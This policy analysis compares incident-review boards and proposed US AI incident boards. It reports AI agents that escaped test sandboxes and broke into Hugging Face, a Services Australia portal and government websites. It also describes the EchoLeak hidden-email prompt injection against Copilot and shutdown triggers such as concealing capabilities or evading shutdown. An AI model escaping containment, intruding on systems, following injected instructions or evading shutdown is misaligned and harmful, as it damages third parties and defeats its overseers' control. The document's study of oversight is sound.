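The Australian Government's *Cyber Security (Cyber Incident Review Board) Rules 2025* (2025) let the minister dismiss a member only for listed reasons, such as misbehaviour, incapacity, bankruptcy or missing three meetings in a row. A blanket dismissal like Huffman's would probably be unlawful. The protection has two weak points. The minister may dismiss a member whose paid work, in the minister's opinion, "could conflict" with the board's duties, and all seven members have outside employers. The minister also writes the rules, and could change the list after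 28 days of public consultation unless either house of Parliament voted the change down.

The department was still looking for members in September 2025, according to Cyber Daily's *Federal Government begins search for Cyber Incident Review Board members* (2025). The minister, Tony Burke, announced them in May 2026, 17 months after Parliament passed the act. The Department of Home Affairs' *Cyber Incident Review Board established* (2026) lists Narelle Devine, head of information security at the phone company Telstra, as chair. The others work for Boeing Australia, the state-owned broadband company NBN Co, the logistics firm Toll, an electricity distributor, a law firm and a university. None is a serving security agency official, whereas federal officials held most of the votes on the US board.

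Members can still have commercial conflicts of interest. A member with an interest in a case must stay out of it unless the other members decide otherwise, but the act puts the chair on every review panel. If hackers broke into Optus again, Devine would have to judge her employer's main rival or step aside, and the minister could then choose which member replaced her. Outside experts also join each panel, so The Record's report that Australia had not followed Greene's suggestion of adding specialists for individual reviews seems too harsh. But the experts do not get the vote Greene wanted for them, because the board, not the panel, is responsible for the report.

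The chair must ask a company for a document before ordering the company to produce it, and the order must give at least 14 days' notice. The penalty for a company that refuses is roughly A$100,000 and does not increase daily, so a large firm could choose to pay it to keep a damaging document private. A court can also order compliance, but only if the department applies for it. The board therefore depends on the government of the day to enforce its demands, as the US Chemical Safety Board depended on its government in the Transocean case.

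Government bodies can refuse any request from Australia's board. If an incident like SolarWinds happened there, the board would have to rely on the agencies it was examining to cooperate voluntarily. The American department's 2023 draft bill has the same gap.

Material a company supplies is inadmissible against it in most proceedings, whether the company volunteered the material or the chair demanded it. Miller's trade association wanted volunteered and demanded material treated alike in the United States, though this gives companies less reason to volunteer evidence.

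The Australian board must publish its final reports, whereas the US board needed the government to waive confidentiality first. The Australian board is not allowed to apportion blame, but it can publish facts from which readers draw their own conclusions. It could probably have published an account of the theft of Microsoft's key, but it would have had more trouble calling the company's security culture "inadequate".

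The board has no budget of its own. The department lends it staff, who take instructions from the board while working for it. The Remuneration Tribunal (2025), which decides public officials' pay, set fees of A$1,241 and A$971, apparently daily rates for the chair and the other members. A government that had lost interest could keep the board but lend it almost no staff.

By law the board has to announce a review soon after deciding to hold one, and it does not appear to have announced any. At the start of December 2026 the Department of Home Affairs' page about the board, *The Cyber Incident Review Board*, was still inviting experts to apply. Meanwhile, the prime minister's own department examined a cyber incident involving OpenAI's technology at Services Australia, the agency that pays welfare benefits. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*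 criticised both OpenAI and the government's own procedures, but it came from officials who work for the prime minister.

### England's health investigators

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates failures in patient care in England. It began as a branch that the government set up inside the health service in 2017, modelled on accident investigators in other industries. It became a separate body in 2023, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's fact sheet *Health Bill* (2026). HSSIB's investigators can enter premises and demand evidence. In return, the law bars them from passing on most of what they learn. This "safe space" is meant to let a nurse, for example, admit a mistake without giving evidence to a regulator.

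A Conservative government passed HSSIB's statute. Labour took office in July 2024, and its Health Secretary asked Penny Dash to review the many bodies responsible for patient safety. Dash reported in July 2025 that their work overlapped and that investigations produced many recommendations but little tangible improvement. She recommended transferring HSSIB's work to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals and care homes and can prosecute them. The government agreed and put the transfer in its Health Bill in May 2026.

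Ministers argued that hospitals would pay more attention to recommendations from their own regulator, the CQC, and that the CQC would learn from the investigators. Roosevelt had made much the same case for merging the Air Safety Board in 1940. Nearly all of HSSIB's powers would move to the CQC, with an "internal wall" to keep evidence confidential, according to Nuffield Trust's *What does the Health Bill do* (2026). But the government did not yet trust the CQC to run investigations, and promised to delay the transfer until the regulator had fixed performance problems of its own.

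Patient safety managers feared that staff would speak less openly to investigators who shared an employer with inspectors, and doubted that the safe space would last, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). The CQC warned that it might have to argue against itself in the High Court, HSJ reported in *CQC warns Health Bill could leave it fighting itself in court*. That could presumably happen if its inspectors sought evidence that its investigators had to protect.

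In a Commons debate on July 6, one MP said the Dash review "fails to make the case for what it recommends", according to Westminster Brief's *Patient Safety Review* (2026). HSSIB (2026) was more guarded and focused on keeping investigation separate from regulation after the move.

The next day a committee of MPs debated amendments that would have given the investigators independent oversight within the CQC and required ministers to fund them adequately (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 59*). The transfer was still in the bill when it reached its last Commons stages on September 7 and 8 (dates from the Health Foundation's *Briefing*, 2026). The House of Lords held its first main debate on October 13. About a week later ministers dropped the plan, and on October 22 the Department of Health and Social Care updated its fact sheet to say that the bill would preserve HSSIB's current status.

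The same objections had been raised before, but in a different setting. The government has a large majority in the Commons and none in the Lords, where it may have expected to lose a vote or to spend too long winning one. Either explanation would mean that HSSIB's statute helped to save it, because abolishing the body required an act of Parliament, as the Department of Health and Social Care acknowledged in its equality assessment. That requirement also gave opponents of abolition 15 months between Dash's report and the reversal to make their case, whereas the US cyber board's supporters had no such warning.

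### The Dutch Safety Board

The Netherlands has one board for almost every kind of disaster, the Dutch Safety Board. It opened in February 2005 and replaced a board that covered only transport. An explosion at a fireworks depot in Enschede in 2000 and a café fire in Volendam on New Year's Day 2001 had persuaded politicians that covering only transport was too narrow. The board must investigate certain serious accidents, mainly in aviation, shipping and rail, and can choose cases in most other fields. It does not decide guilt or liability.

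The Dutch Safety Board faced an early test of its independence in September 2006, when it criticised the government over a fire that had killed eleven people at a Schiphol airport detention centre the year before. The justice and housing ministers resigned the day it reported. The board continued under the next government and later investigated the shooting down of flight MH17, the earthquakes that gas extraction caused in Groningen, and the government's handling of Covid-19. It has also investigated a case in which attackers exploited a flaw in Citrix software.

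The board's broad remit probably protects it. It is unlikely to run out of work, and no single industry deals with it often enough to make closing it a priority. A minister who wanted to close it out of anger at one report would have to explain who would investigate the next plane crash, since EU law requires every member state to have an independent authority for that.

A board that may investigate almost anything has to turn down far more cases than it accepts, and each refusal can look political. Its compulsory transport cases come first, so a large hack has to compete with chemical fires and hospital failures for the remaining investigators. A general board also has to find specialists for unfamiliar subjects, whereas the NTSB keeps its own metallurgists. Still, a general board seems sensible for a small country, where a separate cyber board might wait years for a case.

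### The European Union's mechanism

The EU's Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, gives the job of reviewing major incidents to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, rather than to a board. ENISA reviews an incident only if the European Commission or a network of national crisis authorities asks and the member states concerned approve. A government embarrassed by an attack on its own systems can therefore prevent a review. The Record reported that the mechanism was still unused in May 2026.

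This would be the hardest of the four arrangements to abolish. The Commission would have to propose repeal, and both the European Parliament and a large majority of national governments would have to agree. The arrangement also has no members to dismiss. But no one has to ask for a review, so it can stay idle indefinitely even if no one abolishes it.

### What a parliamentary majority changes

A British government with a Commons majority can repeal a statute much more easily than an American president can. The Lords can normally delay a bill for about a year but cannot stop it, while a president needs both houses of Congress to pass the repeal, usually with 60 votes in the Senate. HSSIB's statute therefore protected it less than the Chemical Safety Board's did. Its survival in 2026 depended on whether ministers thought repeal was worth the effort, and a more determined government would probably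 have succeeded.

Some parliamentary systems do not share this weakness. Dutch governments are coalitions, and a law to close the safety board would need support from several parties in both houses. Australian governments seldom control the Senate, so repealing the cyber board's act would usually take votes from outside the governing party.

Funding may be the bigger difference. The US Chemical Safety Board has stayed open because Congress can ignore the president's budget requests. In Britain and Australia, the ministers who propose the budget usually have a majority in the house that votes on it, so their spending plans pass almost unchanged. HSSIB and the Australian board also depend on their sponsoring departments, which could shrink them without a separate vote. Both are therefore more vulnerable to budget cuts than the American board, whatever their statutes provide.

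Board members can have stronger job security abroad. British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament, so a statutory limit on dismissals faces no equivalent of *Slaughter*, though a later act could remove the limit.

Australia's board has not yet gone through a change of government, because Labor, which created it, won the 2025 election. The next election is due by 2028. If the opposition wins, the new minister will inherit members whose terms can run until May 2030 and who are hard to dismiss lawfully. The minister could still refuse every set of terms of reference, but the number of refusals would appear in the annual report.

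## Who investigates AI incidents now, and what boards have been proposed?

AI developers mostly investigate their own incidents. When AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, the developers decided what to examine and when to publish it, and no independent body was responsible for finding out why it happened. Some laws require developers to report serious incidents, but reporting an incident does not establish its cause. Since September, members of Congress have proposed at least two boards that would examine AI incidents, but neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

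### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, two of OpenAI's most advanced models escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment meant to keep them away from real systems. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21 and called it "unprecedented", according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

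OpenAI said it would keep working with Hugging Face to review the incident and would share their findings, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Hugging Face could work out what had happened on its own systems, but only OpenAI could say how it had set up the test, what it had asked the models to do and which safeguards it had relaxed.

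Those decisions probably matter more than anything on Hugging Face's side. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reported that METR, which evaluates AI models, is among those who attribute the series of break-ins partly to companies deliberately lowering their guardrails during tests. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank wary of new AI rules, told a House committee in December that the incidents "trace back to human decisions". People had designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. An incident review board would ask about these decisions, although Chilson wanted Congress to rely on existing law.

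Anthropic later reported that its own models had left test environments and reached outside organisations, and by September 10 it had disclosed four such incidents. Google also reported unauthorised activity by its models. OpenAI's agents had accessed government websites in the United States and Australia, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Outside groups such as METR and Redwood Research examine some of this, but companies limit their access and control its scope, terms and timing, as Johnson (2026) pointed out in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*. In September OpenAI announced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases of misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend. The framework may speed up disclosure, but OpenAI wrote it and can change it.

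### The Services Australia breach

The Australian government went a long time without knowing that an OpenAI agent had been inside its systems. OpenAI had asked the internal agent, which lacked some of the safeguards in its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which also runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, but the government said it did not access any personal information.

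The dates below come mainly from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in Australia (2026) | Days since the breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | 0 | The agent enters the portal |
| By August 12 | 54 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| September 10 | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
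| September 11 | 84 | Services Australia's staff notice the email |
| September 15 | 88 | They confirm the weakness in the portal |
| September 19 | 92 | Word has reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator |
| September 24 | 97 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |
| November 10 | 144 | The government publishes its review's recommendations |
| November 23 | 157 | The government gives parliament the emails and messages |

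OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, which it did by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then took at least 29 more days to tell Australia. The second delay is harder to excuse, because by mid-August the company knew which agency its agent had entered.

OpenAI's email went to an address that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public, and nobody there saw it for almost 36 hours. The government's response was slow too, and the warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The government also depended on OpenAI, the company responsible, to understand the break-in to its own system. Officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on September 22, according to Fortune's *Expressed my disappointment* (2026).

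Albanese ordered a review by his own department, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, published on the day he announced the breach, required the department to assess whether Australia's laws, governance and information-sharing were adequate for an AI-related cyber incident. They did not require it to establish why the agent had behaved as it did, or why OpenAI's monitoring had missed that behaviour.

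The terms were also narrower than Albanese's public promises. He had said the inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and how Australia's security agencies had failed to detect the breach. The terms covered only whether existing offences and penalties were adequate in general. The department was to work with Services Australia and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's main cyber intelligence agency, so two of the bodies whose performance was in question helped conduct the review.

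PM&C nevertheless called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures, designed for malicious attacks, did not suit an incident in which nobody had intended harm. Officials were slow to consider what the incident meant for policy because they were unsure whether it was a new kind of event.

Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) noted that the government accepted all 18 recommendations on November 10 but did not release the findings that day. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published the report separately. Recommendation 3 was only to "consider" mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents, without creating a duty or setting a start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government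 plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

Parliament obtained some answers that were outside the review's scope. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to members of a parliamentary committee on AI in early October and described new internal controls. The detailed chronology became public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the government's correspondence. Australia's Cyber Incident Review Board has not announced a review of the breach.

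### What reporting laws require

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to report certain incidents.

| Law | In force | Deadline for a report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
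| New York's RAISE Act | Due in January 2027 | 72 hours | New York State |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | August 2025 | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office |

California's law covers deaths or injuries caused by a loss of control over a model or by unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developers in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

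The Services Australia breach probably fell outside both definitions because it injured nobody and the portal held aggregate statistics. If California's law had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by August 27 at the latest, two weeks before it emailed Australia. But the report would have gone to a California emergency office, which has no duty to pass it to the Australian government. California also exempts these reports from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymised summaries.

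A reporting deadline that starts on discovery also gives a developer little reason to look hard for incidents. OpenAI found the Australian breach by choosing to search old records, and a company that never searched would have had nothing to report.

### Why a report is not an investigation

Chemical companies and airlines must also report serious accidents, and investigators use those reports to decide where to go. The office that receives an AI incident report mostly just files it, because no agency has staff to visit the company, collect the records and interview the engineers. Trey Herr's comparison of an incident report to the label on a folder also applies to AI.

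The reporting company also writes the account of its own failure. That account may be honest and still wrong, as Microsoft's first explanation of its stolen key was. Microsoft corrected it only after the Cyber Safety Review Board kept asking. No one who receives AI incident reports in California has a role comparable to the board's.

The EU comes closest to an exception, because the Commission can demand documents from a developer, test its model and fine it. But the Commission uses these powers to check compliance with EU law, and it has no duty to tell the rest of the industry publicly what caused an incident. For high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, the AI Act requires the company that supplied the system to investigate a serious incident itself.

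Several bills in Congress would expand AI incident reporting without adding an investigator. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026 to give the government "the information needed to act quickly", according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*.

The FRONTIER Act, from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, goes further by requiring outside checks. The LessWrong analysis *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act* describes three tiers of duties. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an annual independent audit. The largest developers, roughly five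 companies, would have to retain a licensed verification organisation to assess them continuously.

A verification organisation already working inside a company could examine an incident much faster than a board starting from nothing. But it might hesitate to publish a damning account of a client that could replace it. The arrangement would work only if the organisation's licence were worth more to it than any one contract.

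### Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. He said "the public is learning critical details piecemeal" and that companies have little incentive to disclose their own failures.

The bill borrows heavily from the NTSB. The president would nominate five members for five-year terms, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than three could belong to the same party. The board could subpoena witnesses. It would work separately from regulators' reviews and enforcement, and would not assign legal fault or liability. Its staff would include engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts.

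It would investigate attacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. It would also look at weaknesses in the AI supply chain, gaps in federal oversight, and near misses, meaning unauthorised attacks that were "narrowly averted".

Near misses are also worth investigating. Aviation investigators learn a lot from two aircraft that almost collided, and an AI agent stopped just before it reaches a live system may reveal the same flaw as one that gets through. But nobody outside the company sees a near miss in a private test, so the board would depend on voluntary reports, whistleblowers or a separate reporting law to learn of them.

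The definition of an attack could leave out some of the incidents that prompted the bill. The breaches of US government websites would clearly qualify. For Hugging Face, a private company, the board would have to argue that it counts as critical infrastructure. It could do so because the federal government includes information technology among its critical sectors. The Australian portal belongs to a foreign government, so an American board might have no authority to examine that breach, even though the company that ran the agent and held its records is American.

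Under ICAO's Annex 13, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft can send representatives. There is no equivalent procedure for AI agents. PM&C's terms of reference mentioned Australia's work on common international standards for reporting incidents. Such standards would help with notification but would not give Australian investigators access to records in San Francisco.

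Markey's board would also be limited to cyberattacks. If a medical AI system gave thousands of patients the wrong dose, the board would have no obvious role. A narrow remit is easier to staff and less likely to overlap with other agencies, but the bill's list of specialists seems slightly wrong even for break-ins. Forensics experts can trace how an agent got into a network, but explaining why a model pursued an aim nobody gave it requires people who understand how developers train and test models, and most of them work for the companies under investigation.

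That creates the same kind of conflict of interest that the Cyber Safety Review Board had, but a milder one, because members of Markey's board would serve fixed terms and the bill provides for technical staff. The board would also have to coordinate with the Secretary of Commerce.

### The bipartisan review board bill

A second proposal appeared on November 18, during the outages that hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and others. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported that the bill would create a single board for cyber and AI incidents. Lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for AI agents that federal agencies use, and closer coordination between CISA and technology providers.

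Having one board investigate both cyber and AI incidents makes sense when the incidents are break-ins. The same investigators could work on a Chinese hacking group and a runaway AI agent, and a board with two kinds of case is less likely to sit idle. But AI cases could wait behind large hacks by foreign governments, which happen often and attract intelligence agencies' attention.

Support from both parties gives this bill a better chance of passing than Markey's, at least in theory. It also gives a later government less reason to see the board as its opponents' creation.

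### Warner's AI Risk Board

In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner proposed a board with a similar name. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would place an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that writes technical standards. The board would develop ways to test which AI capabilities pose a serious national risk and write best practices for developers, but it would have no duty to investigate.

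The heads of NIST, CISA and the NSA and the secretaries of Commerce and the Treasury would each choose at least one member. The Commerce Secretary would add experts from outside government, including some who work for AI developers. Members would serve terms of up to three years, renewable once, and elect their own chair. The chair would nominate replacements for vacant seats, and the other members would vote on them.

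The conflict-of-interest rules are stricter than the Cyber Safety Review Board's in one respect, because members would have to publicly disclose their relevant financial and employment ties. That would address part of Andrew Garbarino's complaint that outsiders could not check how the cyber board handled recusals. Members could not take part in decisions from which they or their employers would "directly and materially benefit", but the rules do not specify whether harm to a competitor counts as a direct benefit.

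A separate section of the bill covers AI incidents. It would require NIST, within a year, to let companies, public bodies, civil society groups and researchers share information about these incidents voluntarily and confidentially. NIST would link all reports of the same event to one identifier and separate safety failures from security breaches.

Its definition of a safety incident is far broader than California's. An event would count if it materially increased the risk of endangering life, health, property or the environment, even if no one was hurt. The Hugging Face breach would fit this definition much more easily, but nobody would have to report it. Such a database could show which kinds of failure recur if companies contributed, but voluntary contributors tend to leave out the cases that embarrass them most.

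### Keeping the evidence

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran and the California Democrat Ted Lieu introduced on July 23, is mainly about stopping a dangerous model. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. Triggers could include an AI concealing its capabilities or evading shutdown, a loss of control, at least ten deaths, and at least $100 million in economic damage.

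Its most useful clause for investigators would require developers to report incidents and preserve forensic records. Regulators require planes to carry flight recorders that can survive a crash, but the record of an AI agent's actions is ordinary data, which a company can delete to save storage or because nobody has noticed a problem. OpenAI could reconstruct the June breach in August only because it still had the records of its runs.

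The bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue, and generally to models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to develop. Penalties could reach $20 million a day, far more than the roughly A$100,000 that Australia's cyber board can threaten. If a smaller developer's AI agent broke into a hospital's systems, the bill would not require the developer to keep the evidence.

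The record-keeping clause would require records that an investigator could use later, but it would not create an investigator. The Department of Homeland Security would be the obvious body to review the records, but if it had ordered a shutdown, or failed to order one in time, it would be reviewing its own decision. A separate board with a right to the same records would avoid this conflict, but no bill yet includes both the clause and such a board.

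### The voluntary accord

On September 29, the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, joined President Trump in signing an accord on the safety of the most powerful models. Each participating company promises to set up its own controls and an oversight team, hire outside auditors, and have an independent committee review the auditors' findings. Lau and colleagues describe this as a bet on self-policing.

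An external auditor can catch weaknesses before they cause harm, which an incident review board cannot do. But an audit normally checks a company's controls against an agreed standard, while an investigation starts with an incident and follows the evidence, even to problems the standard missed. If the committee only reviews audits, it might not learn of an incident like the one at Hugging Face until months later, as one item in a larger file.

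The accord also has no legal force. Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups in a letter urging the Senate to pass binding standards. They wrote that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". The Australian case supports their argument, because OpenAI decided what to tell the government and when.

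In early September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills meant to make outside scrutiny of AI more reliable. SB 813 sets up a framework for certifying independent AI evaluators, and AB 1405 sets up state registration for AI auditors. A future board could use those evaluators, since it would need specialists who do not work for a developer.

In the same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. A blocked bill can still pass, but it needs committee time, floor time and usually 60 votes. A bill to create an AI incident board would probably face the same obstacles.

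### Investigate or prosecute?

Some members of Congress would rather enforce existing law than create a new body. At a House Oversight Committee hearing on December 2, Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, said he wanted to know where existing laws fall short and mentioned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The act requires an intent to gain unauthorised access, and in many of the reported cases no person asked the agent to break in. Senator Josh Hawley, also a Missouri Republican, has suggested amending the act to make developers criminally liable for their agents' hacks. Australia is considering a related offence of failing to prevent such hacks.

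Criminal liability would give companies a strong reason to secure their tests, even without a board, but it would also give their lawyers a strong reason to limit what engineers tell anyone. The NTSB handles this problem by having safety investigators lead unless the crash looks like an intentional crime. Markey's bill would similarly keep the board's work separate from enforcement, leaving prosecutors free to build their own case.

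Burlison also objected that a regulation that takes two or three years to write may be out of date by the time it is finished. That objection is serious for a rule about a particular type of model, but weaker for a board that writes no rules and decides what to examine after each incident. The statute's definition of an incident could still go out of date, and Markey's already looks narrow.

### Where the bills stand

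| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would add | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act | Markey (Democrat) | A board with subpoenas | Introduced in September |
| Cyber and AI review board bill | Both parties | A board for both subjects | Proposed in November |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Warner (Democrat) | A standards board and a voluntary incident database | Dates from July |
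| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Incident reports, preserved records, shutdown orders | Introduced in July |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Moran (Republican) | Incident reports | Introduced in June |
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (Democrat), Obernolte (Republican) | Incident reports and outside audits | Released by July |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer, Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Published safety frameworks and civil penalties | Outline only, from November |

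None of these is law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. After the midterm elections, Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress (Starks, 2026, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*), but President Trump can veto what they pass.

Seven of the 26 founding members of a new House caucus on AI safety are Republicans, a notable share given the White House's opposition to regulating AI, according to Smalley (2026) in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*. The caucus plans to gather developers, independent experts and officials to brief lawmakers after AI security incidents. Briefings are quicker to arrange than investigations, but nobody has to attend them or hand over documents.

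At the December 2 hearing, House Democrats promised to start their own investigations of AI companies in January. Their committees will be able to subpoena records that no outside body has yet obtained. But one party's majority will choose the targets and write the findings, and the committees could lose the expertise they build if that majority changes in 2029.

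## Which design would help an AI incident board outlast a government?

A statute and a yearly appropriation would give an AI incident board the best chance of lasting, but neither protects its members from dismissal. Senator Markey's design is the strongest proposal so far, but a hostile president could still halt the board's work at once by dismissing three of its five members, or keep it from ever starting if the first nominations fell to that president. Congress could limit the damage by letting career staff finish open cases and by requiring AI developers to keep evidence whether or not the board has members.

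### The proposals against the four needs

A board needs a legal basis, members, money and access to evidence. The table includes the Cyber Safety Review Board because the Secretary of Homeland Security could appoint new members without Congress and assign the board to review a break-in by an AI agent.

| Design | Legal basis | Members | Money | Access to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markey's board | Statute | The president nominates five and the Senate confirms them | A new appropriation every year | Subpoenas |
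| Warner's AI Risk Board | Statute, inside NIST | Agency heads choose the first members, who then vote on replacements | Probably NIST's budget | What companies volunteer |
| Cyber Safety Review Board, refilled | Executive order and departmental charter | The department chooses them and can dismiss them | The department's budget | What companies volunteer |

The bipartisan bill that DiMolfetta reported in November would also create its board by statute, which would make the board hard to abolish.

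The bill text from Senator Warner's office (2026) gives the Commerce Secretary 90 days to set up a board whose members would vote on their own replacements, so a president could not empty it by neglect. Warner's board would not investigate incidents, and a board with subpoena power might not be able to fill its seats this way, since the Constitution reserves the appointment of federal officers to the president, the courts and the heads of departments.

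### Markey's board under a hostile president

This test assumes that Markey's board has a quorum of three, like the NTSB's, and that its statute has no removal protection or holdover rule.

A president can stop a new board by nominating nobody. The revived Administrative Conference, for example, could not spend its money until it had a chair. If Markey's bill became law in 2027, President Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, would make the first nominations.

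A full board takes longer to lose its quorum when a president leaves vacancies unfilled. If one term ended each year, the quorum would last almost three years. But if all five members took office in October 2029 on full five-year terms, their terms would all end in October 2034, leaving the board empty less than two years after a hostile president took office in January 2033. Congress can prevent this by giving the first members terms of different lengths.

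Dismissals are much faster. In 2026 Trump fired the entire National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, in a single day, according to PYMNTS (2026). Members of Markey's board would have a better case in court than the NTSB's Alvin Brown had, because their job would be to investigate and report, not to judge appeals. They would still need a removal protection to enforce and a judge who accepted that the board has no executive power. Brown waited almost 17 months for a trial court ruling, and he lost. The board would stop working when its members were dismissed, possibly on the president's first day.

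If the president requested a budget of $0 but dismissed nobody, the board would probably survive, as the Chemical Safety Board has six times. A new board would be more vulnerable because a stopgap law extends the previous year's funding, and a board in its first year has none. Putting a budget figure in the founding statute would not solve this. For example, a House draft from June would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is about seven times the Chemical Safety Board's budget, but an authorisation only permits Congress to grant the money later.

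A loss of subpoena power would be harder to notice. If the board relied on the Justice Department to enforce its subpoenas and the department stopped doing so, the board could stay open and keep publishing, but only about companies that chose to cooperate. Giving the board the NTSB's right to go to court itself would fix this, as long as the board had enough members to authorise a case.

Several simple clauses in its statute would make the board harder to stop. A holdover rule or the Chemical Safety Board's looser quorum would help if a president neglected to fill seats, but not if a president dismissed every member. To guard against dismissals, Congress could let career staff finish and publish investigations already under way, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff could in 2025. NTSB office directors already approve some reports without a vote of the members. A president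 might still pressure the staff, but could not end their investigations just by removing the board's members.

### Evidence that disappears

Unlike the aircraft wreckage that the NTSB collects, the evidence from an incident involving an AI agent is data. Most of it is on the developer's computers, and some may be gone within seconds.

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) write that investigators need activity logs, documents on how the developer built and changed the system, and details of the tools the agent could use. The logs should cover everything the agent received and did, including its reasoning text, the notes a model writes while working through a task.

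Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public notices described what could happen but did not explain why Copilot followed the email's instructions. Its reasoning text might show why, though such text does not always reflect how a model reached its decision.

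An agent's harmful act may depend on something it read or stored many steps earlier, so *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends recording the path that led to the incident, with the reasoning text and any memory that the agent could rewrite. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that the memory systems of current agents may not allow this tracing, and that detailed logs of users' activity create privacy risks even after a company removes names.

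*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence by how quickly it disappears. The table condenses this ranking.

| Evidence | How long it lasts | Who can usually reach it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's internal state on the chips | Until the next request, or less | Almost nobody, unless the operator had set up a recording |
| The full text the model was given | Lost with the request unless someone logs it | Whoever runs the agent |
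| Logs of requests and actions | As long as the company chooses, or the law requires | Whoever runs the agent |
| The trained model | Stable, but the developer may replace or retire it | The developer |
| Training data and methods | The most stable | The developer |

An organisation harmed by an agent can usually see only what the agent did to its systems, while the developer holds the evidence most likely to explain the cause. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this an inversion, and it fits the Australian case, where officials understood the breach of their own portal only after OpenAI briefed them. Outsiders can question a public chatbot, but the agent that entered the portal was internal to OpenAI, so nobody outside the company could question it without permission.

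A developer may also update the model between the incident and the investigation without telling anyone, so an investigator may unknowingly test the wrong model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", a time-stamped record that ties a behaviour to the exact model, settings and context that produced it. Their proposals are sensible, but they acknowledge that nobody has evaluated their procedure across a set of real investigations.

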